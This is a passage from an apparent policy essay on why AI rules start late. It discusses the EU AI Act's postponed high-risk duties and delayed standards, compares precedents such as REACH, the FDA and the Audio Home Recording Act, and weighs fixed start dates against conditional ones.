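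Part of the problem was that almost every product had the same deadline, whereas REACH gave chemical companies three deadlines spread over nearly eight years. Frontier AI has too few developers to produce millions of filings, but an agency with a few dozen staff could still fall behind if every developer filed at once.

### How the EU moved its own dates

Under the European Commission's proposal of November 2025, the AI Act's high-risk duties for uses such as hiring would have begun six months after the Commission declared that companies had enough support to comply, or on 2 December 2027 at the latest. A declaration could therefore only have made the duties start sooner. If the Commission had made one on 1 December 2026, for example, they would have begun in June 2027.

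When legislators dropped the condition, they gave companies a date to plan around but ruled out an earlier start. The public seems to have lost little by this so far, because most of the standards still don't exist.

The standards bodies took an unusual step in October 2025 to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if a draft does well in the public enquiry, where national members comment on it, the bodies will publish it without a final vote and deal with the comments in the next version. This gets a standard out sooner, but it means publishing some faults that people have already pointed out.

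The first standard to benefit was the one on quality management, the procedures a company uses to keep its AI systems in line with the law. In October 2025, the standards bodies expected to open the enquiry within weeks. They adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The process from enquiry to legal effect therefore took about a year. If the other standards take as long, a draft that enters its enquiry in December 2026 will take effect just as the duties begin, leaving companies no time to use it beforehand.

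The standards still in development include those on risk management and trustworthiness, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. These topics are closer than quality management to the technical questions that made the EU wait.

The European Parliament gives the revised deadline for the standards work as August 2025, while a Council of the EU timeline gives August 2026. The standards bodies missed both deadlines for most of the work.

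The original timetable was probably unrealistic. European standards take six years on average, and the Commission wants to cut that to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The Commission had given the standards bodies less than two years for AI. At the average pace, work that began in May 2023 would finish in 2029, after both of the new start dates.

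Outsiders have also had trouble following the process. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Whether Brussels only bought time

Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". She argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that legislators should have reduced those demands instead of postponing them. She is not asking for the rules to start sooner.

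She is mostly right about the core duties. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, advises clients that the requirements on risk management, documentation and checks before sale have not changed, and warns them not to treat the extra time as a reason to delay.

The amendment also changed the content of the rules, as well as their dates. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a narrower definition of the safety components that count as high-risk, lighter duties for AI in machinery, and easier terms for medium-sized companies. Legislators also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and gave the AI Office stronger powers over some systems.

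The postponement may also have given companies a reason not to prepare for the next deadline. It came into force six days before the duties for uses such as hiring were due to begin. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to, while those that had counted on a delay had saved it. If companies expect another postponement in 2027, fewer will prepare, and their lack of readiness will become an argument for granting one.

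### Waits that ended on schedule

Many waiting periods end when the law says they will. REACH's registration deadlines held, and the GDPR applied on the day the EU had set two years earlier. The AI Act's first bans took effect in February 2025, its duties for general-purpose models began that August, and enforcement of those duties started a year later. The high-risk duties did not begin on 2 August 2026 as planned, but most of the act's remaining rules did, including people's right to know when they are dealing with an AI system.

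The AI Act provides the best comparison because the same institutions postponed some of its dates and kept others. They postponed the high-risk duties, which depended on unfinished standards, but kept the date for general-purpose models, whose developers could use the Code of Practice that was ready in July 2025. The code seems to have been a good enough substitute for standards to keep that date in place. Lobbying may also explain part of the difference, since the high-risk duties affect far more companies.

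How easily a government can postpone a rule matters too. The FDA did it by publishing guidance, without a vote or public comment. Congress did so by adding a few lines to a bill it was going to pass anyway. The EU needed a proposal from the Commission and agreement between the Parliament and the Council, which took eight months.

We can't estimate how often delays overrun from these few well-known cases, because long overruns are more likely to become well known. But the cases do suggest that a rule with a finished text and a start date is much more likely to begin on time than one nobody has written. The draft Great American AI Act has elements of both. Its bar on state enforcement and its federal duties would lapse together, so companies and safety groups might both ask Congress for an extension.

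### Can legislators correct an early law?

The EU amended the AI Act about two years after adopting it, and the amendment took only eight months to go from proposal to law. At least one change corrected a fault. To find out whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, a company may need data on people's ethnicity, which privacy law restricts. The original act gave only providers of high-risk systems a special legal basis for using such data, and the amendment extended it to other AI systems and models.

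Eight months is quick for legislation, but if AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow almost fivefold in that time. The amendment also shows that legislators can loosen an early law as easily as they can repair it.

New York changed its RAISE Act even faster, before the law took effect. This is good evidence that early laws can be changed. But the changes came out of bargaining with the governor, and nobody had yet complied with the act, so they are poor evidence that legislators learn from how early laws work in practice.

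A law can also let a regulator update parts of it. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it, and can change the threshold without new legislation. A small but capable model such as o1-mini could therefore come under the EU's stricter duties, although California's law would not cover it.

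A flexible definition helps only if the agency is willing and able to use it quickly, as the e-cigarette case shows. From 2009, the FDA could extend its tobacco rules to new products without going back to Congress. It had first tried to regulate e-cigarettes as medical products, until a court stopped it. Cullen and colleagues report that 1.5% of high-school students were using e-cigarettes in 2011, but the FDA didn't complete the extension until 2016.

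### A law that technology left behind

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 shows the risk of building a law around one kind of machine. Record companies feared that digital tape would let people make perfect copies of copies. Congress required manufacturers of digital audio recorders to include a system that blocked such copies, and to pay royalties on the recorders and blank tapes.

The act covered only machines whose recording function was designed or marketed mainly for copying music, so it left out personal computers. Within a few years, people were copying music on computers. In 1999, a federal appeals court decided in *RIAA v. Diamond Multimedia* that the act didn't cover a portable music player that took its files from a computer's hard drive, and Congress didn't change the definition.

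The act probably did little damage by becoming obsolete, since it mostly burdened devices that few people bought. The larger problem was that it no longer did what Congress had intended. An outdated compute threshold could fail in the same way, and could also become a growing burden as ordinary models pass it.

American thresholds are hard to update because legislators wrote the numbers into statutes. California's 10²⁶ threshold stays in force until the legislature passes another bill, whatever researchers learn in the meantime. The Toxic Substances Control Act is a discouraging precedent, since Congress took forty years to reform its testing rules. In Europe, the Commission gave up on a full revision of REACH, but it can still amend the technical annexes without a new law.

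Early rules therefore seem easiest to correct when the legislature sets the duty and lets a regulator adjust the technical details, and hardest when the statute itself contains the detail most likely to go out of date. A legislature that doesn't trust regulators to make these adjustments could instead give the threshold an expiry date, which would force it to reconsider the number. But the whole rule could lapse if the legislature deadlocked.

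### Who controls the condition?

If nobody knows when the tests will be ready, it seems sensible for a rule to take effect when they are, rather than on a fixed date. The weakness is that whoever controls whether this condition is met may prefer that it never is.

The spaceflight learning period has a fixed end date, but Congress has treated the date as one to move whenever the industry seems unready. Operators largely control how ready they seem, because they decide how often to fly, what safety data to share and how much effort to put into voluntary standards. As long as they seem unready, they avoid the rules. This doesn't mean that anyone has deliberately held back. Competitors have ordinary commercial reasons not to share data about their accidents, but under the learning period, withholding that data also helps to postpone regulation.

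The Commission's 2025 proposal was better designed because the companies did not control the condition and there was a final date. Companies that wanted to avoid the duties could have slowed the standards, but they could not have prevented the duties from starting.

A made-up example shows the effect of a final date. Suppose a rule starts when a committee finishes its standards, and the committee has a 25% chance of finishing in any given year. The chance that the rule still hasn't started after four years is 32%. If companies can slow the work enough to cut the yearly chance to 10%, that rises to 66%. If the rule must start within two years even if the standards aren't finished, the chance is zero in both cases, provided that legislators don't move the date.

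Rules that take effect when a test finds a dangerous capability have a similar weakness if the developer runs the test. A final date would help there too, if the safeguards applied from that date unless the developer could show that the risk was low.

A rule with a fixed start date may take effect before anyone has the tools to comply well. Large companies can hire experts to interpret the law, but small ones may need the standard. In October 2026, the Commission proposed clearer rules for a fallback called "common specifications", technical requirements that can stand in when the full standards aren't ready. It also wants to let companies use interim results from the standards bodies to show that they comply.

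For AI, the fallback would have to exist well before December 2027. If the risk-management standard is still missing next summer and nothing has taken its place, companies will be able to argue for another postponement on the same grounds as in 2025.
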